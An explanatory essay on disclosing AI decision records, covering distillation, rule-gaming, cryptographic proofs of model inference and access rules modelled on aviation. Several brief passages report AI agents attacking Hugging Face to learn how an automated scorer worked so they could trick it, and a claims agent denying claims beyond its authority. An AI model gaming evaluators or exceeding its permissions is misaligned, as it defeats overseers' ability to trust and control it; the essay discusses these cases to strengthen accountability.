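Reasoning text is valuable to rivals because they can train their own models on it. This technique, called distillation, can work with little material. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning text and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The model solved 8 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition before this training and 15 after it, or 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer.

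DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes distillation on a larger scale. The company trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and it scored 72.6% on the same competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic competes with all three, so its account warrants some caution, but the experiments leave little doubt that the method works.

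A company that published the reasoning behind a million decisions a day would release more examples in one day than DeepSeek used. Publishing the traces of one incident would reveal much less. OpenAI's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, close to the number in the *s1* experiment, but Muennighoff and colleagues chose their questions for quality, difficulty and variety. From transcripts of agents struggling with one set of hacking problems, a rival would learn much less about reasoning in general, though it might learn something about hacking.

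Advocates can also argue that developers bear most of the cost. Rivals can already collect outputs from any model on sale, and cheaper imitations may benefit customers. These points are fair, but imitation can also spread dangerous capabilities to developers who leave out the safeguards. And because companies will try to protect their trade secrets, one that had to publish all its models' reasoning text would have a strong motive to make them write down less of their reasoning, which would leave inspectors with less to read too.

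### When knowing the rule defeats it

One objection to full disclosure is that people who know how a system decides will game it, changing their behaviour to get the result they want. Kroll and colleagues, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, give the example of tax cheats who learn how the authorities choose which returns to audit. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that attempts to game a well-designed system serve the system's purpose. Someone who pays off an overdraft to improve her credit rating, for example, becomes a better credit risk. She cannot change many of the other factors, such as her past record. Rudin thinks the systems most open to gaming rely on poor substitutes for what they are meant to measure, such as water use as a sign of benefits fraud.

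A good test is to ask what would happen if everyone did what the rule rewards. If the insurer publishes that it needs a plumber's report within 14 days, more customers will send one in time, and both sides gain. If it publishes that round numbers raise a claim's fraud score, fraudsters will claim €4,187 instead of €4,200 without becoming more honest. Rudin's reply is weakest for systems like the fraud score. Because fraudsters won't supply direct evidence, fraud detection has to rely partly on outward signs, which are easy to change.

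Some rules for catching cheats still work after they are published. A tax office can announce that it audits 2% of returns at random, and nobody can use that to avoid an audit. It can also publish how often its checks catch fraud and how often they wrongly flag honest people, while keeping its list of warning signs secret.

A large collection of decision records could reveal all of a hidden rule, even though a single record reveals very little. If the insurer published every claim with its score and outcome, a fraud ring could work out which details raise the score, even if the formula stayed secret. An operator that wants to protect a detection rule therefore has to limit both how many records it publishes and what each one contains.

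AI agents can game rules too. Forlini reports that the outside investigators told Fortune that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Publishing the details of a test that is still in use could give later agents that kind of information without an attack. A test can be published once its operators have replaced it.

### How people behave on the record

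The record of an AI decision includes the actions of people, such as the handler who approved it and the engineer who raised a limit. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2005) studied how such people behave when others can see what they do. He distinguished between revealing an expert's actions and revealing their consequences. If others see her action but don't find out whether it was right, an expert who cares about her reputation may ignore what she knows and do what people expect of a capable expert.

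The claims handler can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose 70% of claims with high fraud scores really are fraudulent. Half of all handlers are able and always recognise fraud, and the other half are right 80% of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, able handlers deny 70% of these claims, and weaker ones deny

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

A reader who sees only the decision can then work out how likely it is that the handler is able:

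after a denial: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%

after an approval: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%

So a handler looks better if she denies the claim, even when she believes from the papers that it is honest. If the reader also learns whether the claim was honest, a correct decision raises the estimate to 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 56%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero, because able handlers never make mistakes in this example. She then does best by trying to decide correctly.

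The model leaves out much of what happens in real committees and offices. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tests how publication affected the committee that sets American interest rates. Committee members had believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. In 1993 the members learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. The researchers used software that sorts text by topic to compare how members spoke before and after this change. They expected newer members to react more strongly because those members had more of a reputation left to build.

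They found that publication led newer members to prepare better and refer more to data, but also to take less part in open debate and keep closer to the chairman's views. They then measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others said later. Newer members became more influential after the change, which suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

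This evidence doesn't support the claim that publication ruins honest discussion. It also doesn't show that immediate publication would be harmless, because the members knew nobody outside would read their words for five years. It suggests that an insurer should publish a handler's reasons only after the outcome of a case is known, if at all. The homeowner needs those reasons sooner than the public does, and the insurer can give them to her without publishing them.

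Delaying publication does not protect the model's reasoning text, because a company could train the model well before then to leave embarrassing plans out of it, as Baker and colleagues did in their experiment.

### What to withhold, and for how long

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2018), the philosopher Paul de Laat weighed many of these drawbacks, including the loss of privacy, gaming, the damage to companies' competitive position, and how little people would gain from seeing systems that are hard to understand anyway. He concluded that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency, and that extending it to the general public is normally inadvisable. He was writing about models that score or classify people, before companies had agents whose attacks outsiders might need to study.

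His conclusion is right for the complete archive of a system that handles people's private affairs. Privacy alone is reason enough not to publish that archive, since the details that make a file worth reading are often the ones that identify someone, and nobody can take them back once they are public. The risk of gaming is also reason enough not to publish detection rules, but only while they are in use. Publishing reasoning text in bulk would expose it to extensive copying and give companies a reason to make the text less useful.

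The remaining drawbacks don't justify the same secrecy. For most security risks, publication should wait until the people affected have fixed the flaw, and the few passages that would still help an attacker should be removed. The central-bank evidence supports delaying the publication of internal discussions, though perhaps not for five years. Embarrassment is not on de Laat's list and shouldn't be a reason to withhold anything.

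The case for Delangue's demand is fairly strong. The traces of the July attack came from a company's own test, their number is limited, and many people have an interest in preventing another attack. OpenAI could publish the traces after removing credentials, other people's data and any methods that remain dangerous. That would give defenders most of what he asked for, including the prompt.

But redaction brings back the problem Busuioc and colleagues describe, because whoever chooses what to black out also controls what the public learns. An operator could remove its own mistakes along with the passwords. As of late November 2026, companies still decided what to report about such incidents, and when and how, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). So someone outside the company has to compare the published version with the original and confirm that each deletion has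 a legitimate reason. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators had already read unredacted transcripts from the week of the attack and could have made that comparison.

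## Proving facts about a decision without showing it

Checking a redacted record against the original requires reading the original. For some questions, no outsider needs to read it, because the company can prove a fact about a document while keeping the document secret. For example, an insurer could prove that it scored a claim with the same rule it applies to every other customer, without revealing the rule to fraudsters. Such proofs start from a commitment, a short value that fixes a document's content without revealing it.

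### Sealing a rule in advance

Suppose the insurer sends any claim with a fraud score above 0.7 to a claims handler. In January it wants to fix that threshold without announcing it, so it computes

C = H(m, r)

Here m is the message, "threshold 0.70", and r is a long random number that the insurer generates for this one commitment and keeps secret. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and C is the 32-byte result, which the insurer publishes. To open the commitment later, the insurer reveals m and r, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with C.

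The random number r hides the message, just as it protects the hash of a deleted record from guessing. A fraudster could try all 101 thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00, but if r has 256 random bits, he would also have to guess r from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Kao's proposed fixed-size evidence records use plain hashes without a random number, so they would not hide a value that someone can guess.

The commitment also binds the insurer. To pass off the message as "threshold 0.50", it would have to break the hash function by finding a different pair, m′ and r′, with H(m′, r′) = H(m, r).

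Both guarantees assume that the attacker has limited computing power. For very sensitive records, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, point to the Pedersen commitment, which hides the message even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its binding is weaker, however, because if C reveals nothing about the message, every possible message must have some r that fits C. An insurer with unlimited computing power could find the r for a different message.

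Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that nobody has to guard it. Years later, a court can order the insurer to open the commitment. If the insurer has lost r, or committed to gibberish, the court will know that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest the court could then punish the insurer and assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

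### Proving that the rule produced the decision

Publishing a rule does not prove that the company followed it in a particular case. Kroll and colleagues want operators to show that they fixed their rules in advance and applied them consistently, a property the researchers call procedural regularity. Their method combines cryptographic commitments with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

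To see how it works, suppose the insurer replaces the outside fraud tool with a secret rule of its own:

score = 0.46 × new policy + 0.35 × round amount + 0.19 × earlier claim

Each factor is 1 if it applies to the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The homeowner's policy is eight months old, she has claimed exactly €4,200, and she has never claimed before. Her score is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81, so the rule sends her claim to a handler. The insurer and the homeowner's lawyer would proceed as follows:

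1. In January the insurer publishes a commitment to the formula and the 0.7 threshold.
2. On 14 May it commits to the homeowner's details and to the outcome. It gives her the random numbers for both, so she can check that it used the right details and recorded the outcome she received.
3. It computes a proof that it knows a rule, an input and an outcome that match the three commitments, and that this rule turns this input into this outcome.
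4. The lawyer runs a public program on the commitments and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects them.

The lawyer never learns the weights or the threshold. If other customers' proofs refer to the same January commitment, she also knows that the insurer used the same rule for them.

In this case, however, the agent denied the claim without involving a handler. The insurer can't prove that its rule produced the denial, because the rule's output for this claim is "handler". The missing proof would give the homeowner good evidence of a breach, even though nobody outside the company has seen the rule. This only works if the insurer has a duty to supply a proof with every decision, because otherwise it could choose not to send one.

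A proof can also cover a property of the rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The software computes the score once with each gender, and the proof shows that the two scores match.

Decisions that involve chance need an extra safeguard. Kroll and colleagues use the example of the American diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year. The software drew its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. They propose generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed, which the State Department can't choose alone.

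Language models raise the same problem. Suppose the agent would deny a borderline claim in 55 of 100 runs. An insurer that picked its own random seeds could run the claim five times and have a 98% chance of at least one denial. It could then prove truthfully that the model had produced that denial. To prevent this, the insurer could derive the seed from a secret number it had committed to long before, a number the homeowner wrote on her claim form, and the claim's identifier. It must also commit to the input before it learns her number, or it could try small changes to the wording until one gave a denial.

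### Why checking is cheaper than repeating

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an operator claims that A × B = D, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications of individual numbers.

A checker can do much less work with a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. She picks a column x of 4,096 random numbers and tests whether

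A × (B × x) = D × x

This takes about 50 million multiplications (3 × 4,096²). If even one entry of D is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the operator had to commit to D before it knew x. When the calculation uses whole-number remainders after division by a prime near 2 billion, a wrong D passes at most about once in 2 billion attempts.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to an entire calculation. The checker works with commitments to the matrices instead of the matrices themselves. A zero-knowledge system also uses random values to mask the numbers she sees. Nobody has to send the random challenges, because the operator's software derives them by hashing the proof so far, and the operator can't control the hash's output.

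### Three ways to check a language model

The insurer's real agent runs on a language model with billions of numbers instead of a formula with three. The homeowner's investigator wants to know whether the model the insurer named produced the denial. A model card, the document in which a developer describes its model, can't settle this. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note, it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. An operator can supply better evidence in three ways:

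| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment | Re-execution by a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Committed weights, the prompt and the random seed | The weights, the program and the prompt, inside a protected processor | The weights, prompt, seed and settings, which the checker receives |
| What comes out | The answer and a proof | The answer and a signed statement of which code ran | A verdict on whether the answer fits the checker's own run |
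| Whom one must trust | Nobody in particular, if the cryptography and its software are sound | The chip's maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | The checker, who must be honest and keep the material secret |
| Cost | Tens of times an ordinary run | Usually a modest slowdown | Up to one more run for each answer checked |

Proofs have become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Solberg's own system, Sable, proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. By Solberg's comparison, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

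If each of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims needed one such run, proving them all would cost about $640 a day and keep 11 processors busy around the clock. This is affordable, but storing the proofs would be a burden. Each proof takes up about 135 megabytes, so one day's proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes, while a year's claims fill 18 terabytes.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Each reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. The insurer would reach that number in two days. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect. The commitment is also easier to trust with an open model, since anyone can recompute it from the published weights. With a closed model, unless someone has examined the weights behind the commitment, the proof establishes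 only that the insurer used the same unknown model each time.

Sable also changes the model. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, but an ordinary language model's results can vary because its rounding depends on the server's load. Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which removes the variation but makes the model slightly less accurate. On one standard text collection, the converted model's first choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The insurer would have to test the converted model and use it for real claims, because the proof applies only to that version.

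Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg, whose system competes with it, reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes each, and one processor can handle about 111 tokens per second.

By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most probable continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. If the insurer deleted the last paragraph of a denial letter, which explains how to appeal, the rest would still pass verification. Sable checks both the sampling and where the reply ends.

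FlashProve keeps a model's weights hidden for only a limited number of proofs, at most 688,127 batches per commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to remove this limit by masking everything that depends on the weights with fresh random values in every proof. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

Other work aims for smaller proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one component at a time, and each component's proof is under 4 kilobytes. One type of component took about 6.3 seconds to prove at the size used in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Insurers would use much larger models, which are a harder test of the method.

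A trusted execution environment avoids most of this overhead. The protected part of the processor hashes the program and the model's weights when it loads them, runs the model, and signs a statement containing the hash and the output. The investigator compares this hash with the approved model's hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety testing. A developer supplies a secret model, an auditor supplies secret test questions, and the protected environment returns a signed result without showing either party the other's material.

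Researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that weakened this kind of hardware attestation. The attacks matter most when the company under investigation owns the machine, because its staff can open it. The insurer's signed statement would be more credible if the processor were in a data centre that the insurer didn't control.

Re-execution is the simplest method to understand. An independent checker gets the model and the prompt, runs them again and compares the results. But as the Feynman experiment showed, two correct runs can give different text. *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying inference, deals with this by giving the checker the operator's random seed. The checker feeds the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would produce. Because she always continues from the recorded text, an early difference doesn't affect later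 comparisons. Ordinary rounding errors change a token only where two candidates were almost tied, as "Queens" and "New York City" were. A different or heavily compressed model departs from the expected tokens more often and by wider margins.

TOPLOC, another approximate method that Solberg describes, has the operator store short fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. A checker running the same model can compare them with her own results. Such tests give statistical evidence. They can catch an operator that secretly uses a cheaper model, but they might miss a tiny change that affected one token because it looks like a rounding difference.

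Checkers can also save money by sampling. Suppose the insurer uses a cheaper model for 5% of its claims, and a checker re-runs 100 claims a day, chosen at random after the insurer has committed to all its answers. The chance that at least one of the 100 came from the cheaper model is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If the insurer cheats on only one of its 10,000 claims, the chance of catching it falls to 1%. Proofs for every decision would cover that claim too.

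For a single disputed denial, re-execution is probably the best choice in late 2026. It works with the model the insurer used, costs little and doesn't depend on the insurer's hardware, but the developer must agree to let a checker use the weights. Proofs make more sense when many people need to check many decisions and won't rely on a single checker. All three methods cover only the model's step from prompt to answer. They don't establish that the agent retrieved the right policy edition, or that the software around the model acted on the answer correctly.

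### Sealed orders and public totals

Courts have a similar problem with electronic surveillance. In the United States, a judge can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data, seal the order so the public can't see it, and forbid the company from telling the suspect. Google received 27,850 requests for user data from American law enforcement in 2016. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such orders, complained that courts often forget to unseal them, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. He proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order.

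Frankle and colleagues designed a system that would let the public check more than a cover sheet. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment to it and the date its seal expires on a public ledger that people can add to but not change. The police or other agency then posts a commitment to its data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request complies with the order. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers. Anyone can check the proofs, and anyone can ask the court to open the order once the seal expires.

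In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system she would have needed a judge's matching commitment as well as a signature, and the company could have checked for that commitment before releasing any data.

The amount the public learns is adjustable. An agency can prove that its request matches one of last month's orders without revealing which one. Judges can sign as members of a group without identifying themselves, because in a quiet district even learning that a particular judge had approved an order could alert a criminal gang.

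The system calculates totals by secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their figures. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 4. Each splits her number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 412 | −230 | −175 | 7 |
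| Second judge | 96 | 310 | −402 | 4 |
| Total | 508 | 80 | −577 | 11 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The three totals sum to 11, but no server has seen either judge's number. Real systems draw the shares from a fixed range so that a single share reveals nothing about the number. With only two judges, each could subtract her own number from 11 to find the other's, so the method protects people best in large groups and when the servers don't publish totals too often.

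In the full design, the servers belong to the twelve regional appeal courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the servers remains secure. In tests on random data, the servers took less than 20 seconds to add up figures from 1,000 judges. When 300 judges' computers did the same work among themselves, they took nearly eight minutes. Answering questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders took much longer, but was still fast enough for a report produced once or twice a year.

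These results come from a prototype that simulated the courts on one computer. MIT CSAIL (2018) quotes Smith calling it a "proof of concept" and hoping that court administrators would adopt it. The system also requires some trust when it is set up, because its proofs depend on keys made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court and other institutions generate the keys jointly, so that forgery would be possible only if all of them were dishonest.

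*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) goes further and proposes proofs that secret records comply with secret rules. Secret rules may be unavoidable for some intelligence work, but the public would then know only that officials had followed a rule it couldn't read.

Insurers could use the simpler parts of this design. Each could commit to its AI denials as it made them, and together they could give a regulator the industry's total without revealing their own figures to competitors. The regulator could also ask how many insurers had agents that denied more than a set share of claims, and start inspections if the number was worrying.

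### False inputs, unfair rules and missing decisions

Like a sealed log, a valid proof can rest on a false input, such as a fraud score that belongs to another customer.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes requiring an agent to collect signed statements from independent sources before it takes a serious action. A central service gives the action a unique identifier, and each source signs its fact together with that identifier and an expiry time. The service checks the signatures and allows the action only if it satisfies a fixed rule. For the water damage claim, the scoring company would sign the score of 0.81 for this claim alone, so the insurer couldn't change it or substitute another customer's score. If a fact requires a calculation, the agent can supply a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation instead.

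This makes it clear who is responsible for each fact, but Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature establishes only that the source vouched for the fact, not that it is true. The homeowner can check her own address and the amount she claimed, but not a score that another company calculated from data she has never seen.

The rule can be unfair, too. Suppose the insurer's secret formula adds 0.2 to the score of everyone in postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The insurer could prove that it applied this rule to every customer. It could even prove that changing a customer's recorded ethnicity would not change her score, since the formula uses only the postcode.

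Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good, and that people first have to decide what kind of fairness a proof should cover. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. In the postcode example, someone would have to compare how the rule affects different groups of customers. The insurer could prove the totals for each group without revealing individual claims, but only after a regulator had decided which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow.

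As with any log, the hardest thing to prove is that the records include every decision. If an agency and a company both stay silent about an illegal request, the surveillance ledger will have no record of it. Frankle and colleagues rely on the judge to check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. This check would miss data that never reaches a court.

An insurer could likewise handle awkward claims outside the system. Customers who know that an agent assessed their claims can help prevent this by demanding proof that the insurer's published Merkle root covers those claims.

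Customers can't detect invented entries, though. Kroll and colleagues point out that a visa lottery's operator could add applicants who don't exist and give their places to anyone it liked. An insurer that denied 400 of 1,000 real claims could add 600 fictitious approvals to the log, which would lower its denial rate from 40% to 25%, and every proof would still be valid. To catch this, someone has to pick entries at random, open them and phone the customers.

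## Deciding who may see which record

Only someone with permission to open customers' records can pick entries from the log and phone the people in them. An insurer holds many kinds of record and gets requests from people with very different reasons for asking, so it needs a rule for deciding who gets that permission and for which records.

### Three access levels

An access level is the group allowed to read a record. The widest is the public. Below it are named parties who accept conditions, such as the homeowner whose water damage claim the agent denied, her lawyer, or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The narrowest is cleared authorities, meaning public bodies and courts whose members are legally allowed to see secret material and have a duty to protect it. A cleared authority with jurisdiction over a case can also read what the named parties can.

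The middle level always needs a list of who may see which records. The homeowner may read her own claim file but not her neighbour's. The auditor may read both but may not discuss one customer's file with the other.

Records that outsiders can't read but about which the operator has proved something don't need their own access level. An access level determines who may read a record, and a record at any level can also have an attestation, which is a statement about it. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in the insurer's agent, and only the national cybersecurity agency may read the technical description. The insurer can still publish a commitment to that description the same day. When the description becomes public a year later, anyone can check that the insurer hasn't rewritten it. A company blog post about the attack is open to everyone but may have no attestation.

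### Qualified and structured transparency

The idea of showing different records to different readers has several sources. Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, proposed "qualified transparency" for search engines and internet carriers. Units inside two American regulators would examine how these companies worked, while respecting legitimate needs for confidentiality. Disclosure then becomes a decision about how much to reveal, to whom and when, rather than a yes-or-no choice. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, similarly defends giving government both qualified duties of transparency and qualified permissions to act in private.

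In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) accepts that some secrecy is justified, since terrorists shouldn't know exactly what security agents are looking for. But he wants people to ask who benefits from each law that limits inquiry. For example, privacy law protects people from their employers' cameras, whereas trade secrecy has helped drug companies hide the dangers of their products.

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply similar reasoning to automated decisions. They argue that if operators can show different information to different audiences, far fewer cases justify full secrecy than people assume. An operator could, for instance, publish its error rates but show its code only to regulators.

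*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces set standards about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

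Sharing information raises three problems. The copy problem is that someone who shares information loses control over how the recipient uses it. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal extra information to make one fact believable. A driving licence proves that a customer is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the doorman everything else on the card. A trusted overseer can help with both, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge.

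Trask and colleagues focus on how to enforce a desired flow of information. They do not specify who should know what, because different communities will answer that differently.

### How aviation handles cockpit recordings

Air-accident law has detailed rules on who may see which record. After a crash, investigators need the pilots' conversations, witness statements and medical files. Courts, regulators, journalists and victims' families may want the same material for other purposes. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, explains how to apply them in its *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016).

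The state in charge of an air accident investigation should publish a final report with the facts, analysis and causes, within 12 months if possible. Annex 13 doesn't restrict flight data recorder readings, but it protects cockpit voice recordings, statements to investigators, medical details, the investigators' own opinions, and draft reports. A state may release these protected records for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations.

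The public never hears the cockpit audio from an air accident investigation, although the final report may include the parts of the transcript relevant to the analysis. Pilots who expect their words to be used against them may speak less freely in the cockpit, and witnesses may stop cooperating, which would leave the next investigation with less evidence.

The authority follows six steps:

1. It identifies the public interest that the request would serve.
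2. It confirms that Annex 13 protects the record.
3. It sends the requester to the record's original source, if the source still has it.
4. If the request is for use in legal or disciplinary proceedings, it checks that they can't settle an important disputed fact without the record.
5. It weighs the interests for and against release.
6. It writes down its reasons.

Annex 13 lists nine factors to weigh, including the requester's intended use, consent, whether the authority can summarise the record or remove identities, any urgent risk to life, and signs of gross negligence or crime. According to ICAO, public curiosity generally doesn't justify release.

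The third step would be especially useful for AI records. ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies, so that other people can still request the originals from whoever made them. Under a similar rule, the insurer couldn't withhold the homeowner's file from her just because a confidential audit was using it.

The comparison with aviation works better for some AI records than for others. An agent's tool calls resemble the readings of a flight data recorder, while the notes of claims handlers and engineers are more like cockpit conversation.

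Countries have also been slow to adopt these protections. A presentation hosted by the aviation safety site SKYbrary (2020) put worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings at 48.91% in October 2020.

### A sorting test

The following test combines these sources, none of which states it in this form:

1. What question does the record answer, and who has standing to ask it?
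2. Would a statistic, a summary or a proof answer the question instead?
3. Whom would release harm, and how?
4. What is the widest access level at which that harm is acceptable?
5. When does the restriction lapse, who may appeal against it, and who logs each reading?

Suppose a journalist has heard that the insurer's agent was denying claims it had no authority to deny, and she asks for every claim file from May to find out how often this happened. The public has standing to ask because many customers may be affected, but a count would answer her question. If the agent denied 212 claims above its €2,000 limit after the waiver expired, the insurer can publish that number and an auditor can check it against the log. The test ends at the second step, and the journalist doesn't need any of the files.

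The homeowner requests her own file because a total of 212 doesn't explain why the agent denied her claim. Releasing it would expose the plumber's phone number and one fraud score. The insurer can black out the number, and a single score reveals little about the scoring rule, so the harm is acceptable if only she and her lawyer read the file. The file stays closed to everyone else for as long as it exists. If the insurer refuses her request, she can appeal to someone outside the company. If the insurer grants it, the log records when she read the file.

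It matters that the question comes before the harm. An operator that starts by looking for harm will find some in almost every record.

The statistic in the second step can be more revealing than the files. Cofone and Strandburg want operators in socially important fields to publish an error profile, which gives the rates of both kinds of mistake, overall and for significant groups. For a fraud tool, the mistakes are flagging honest claims and missing fraudulent ones. Suppose the tool flags 120 of 1,000 honest claims from city postcodes and 40 of 1,000 from elsewhere. The public can then see that honest claims from the city are three times as likely to be flagged, but fraudsters still don't know which details raise a score.

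Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the insurer would have to justify this difference, and disclose more if it couldn't. They acknowledge that operators often have to calculate error rates from the data available, which may not match the outcomes society cares about. The insurer, for example, may never learn that some of the claims it denied were honest.

### Ten kinds of record

The table applies the test to an operator like the insurer, using a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

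| Record | Widest acceptable level | What everyone else gets | When the restriction lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Public | The same figures | No restriction |
| Findings of a completed inspection | Public | The same report | No restriction |
| System instructions | Public, without passwords and fraud-detection rules | A commitment to the full text | For each detection rule, when the insurer stops using it |
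| Tool calls from a serious incident | Public, without other people's data and usable attack steps | A commitment to the full log | For attack steps, after repair |
| Approvals and waivers | Named parties: the auditor and affected customers | Dates, limits and the office responsible | When the related cases close |
| Individual claims | Named parties: the customer, people she authorises, and the auditor | Totals | Never, and the insurer eventually deletes the file |
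| Staff statements to investigators | Named parties: the investigators | The facts established, in the final report | Only if a balancing test favours release |
| Raw reasoning text | Named parties: inspectors, and the customer for most of the text in her own case | Passages that support a published finding | After a review of each case |
| Model weights | Named parties: checkers who can run the model but not copy it | A commitment to the weights | If the developer releases them |
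| Details of an exploited weakness | Named parties who must fix it, or only cleared authorities if no fix exists | Notice of the attack and a commitment to the details | After repair or a fixed deadline |

Access to the weights is restricted because a checker who takes away a copy of the model could keep it forever or have it stolen. She should therefore work on a machine she doesn't control. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compare six types of access for outside evaluators with seven security risks, including model theft and stolen credentials. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Google supported their project.

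It is easier to decide who may see the system instructions. Customers have a strong interest in knowing that the agent must send some claims to a handler, and publishing that rule doesn't help anyone cheat. Knowing the score that triggers a review could help fraudsters, so the insurer can remove it from the published text. An inspector who has read the full text should confirm that the insurer removed nothing else.

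### The hardest cases

It is hard to decide who may see raw reasoning text because there are good arguments for publishing it. It may be the best available clue to why an agent acted, and anyone who chooses extracts can influence what readers conclude. Annex 13 keeps cockpit audio private for the sake of the crew and their families, but a model has no comparable claim to privacy. If a public agency uses AI to decide who gets benefits, the reasoning text may also be the closest thing to a statement of the agency's reasons.

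However, the reasoning text repeats what the model has read. Reasoning about a water damage claim may include the homeowner's address, her debts and what the plumber said about her kitchen. The bundling problem is severe here because the private details are often part of the argument. Publication would also help rivals copy the model and encourage developers to clean up the text, and readers might mistake an incomplete account for a complete one. ICAO gives a similar reason for withholding draft accident reports, which may change before the investigation ends.

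The case for restricting access is stronger for everyday decisions about private people. Inspectors should read the full text and publish the passages their findings depend on. The customer should see the reasoning in her own case, except any fraud-detection rules. But when a developer's own test harms outsiders, as in the Hugging Face attack, the public should be able to read a redacted version of the record, with the redactions checked.

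The details of an exploited weakness raise a different problem, which is how many people can know about it before someone leaks it. Suppose 40 insurers use the same email agent, and attackers have broken into one of them. If each of the other 39 has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99³⁹ = 32%

The 39 insurers should get the details immediately, on condition that they keep them confidential. A cleared authority can't repair their systems alone, and until someone warns the insurers, they remain exposed to attackers who already know the weakness. Telling them carries a 32% chance of informing further attackers, which seems to favour telling only the authority, but leaving every insurer exposed to the existing attackers is a greater harm. The public should get the details after the repair or at a fixed deadline, so that a slow insurer can't keep its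 mistake secret by never fixing it.

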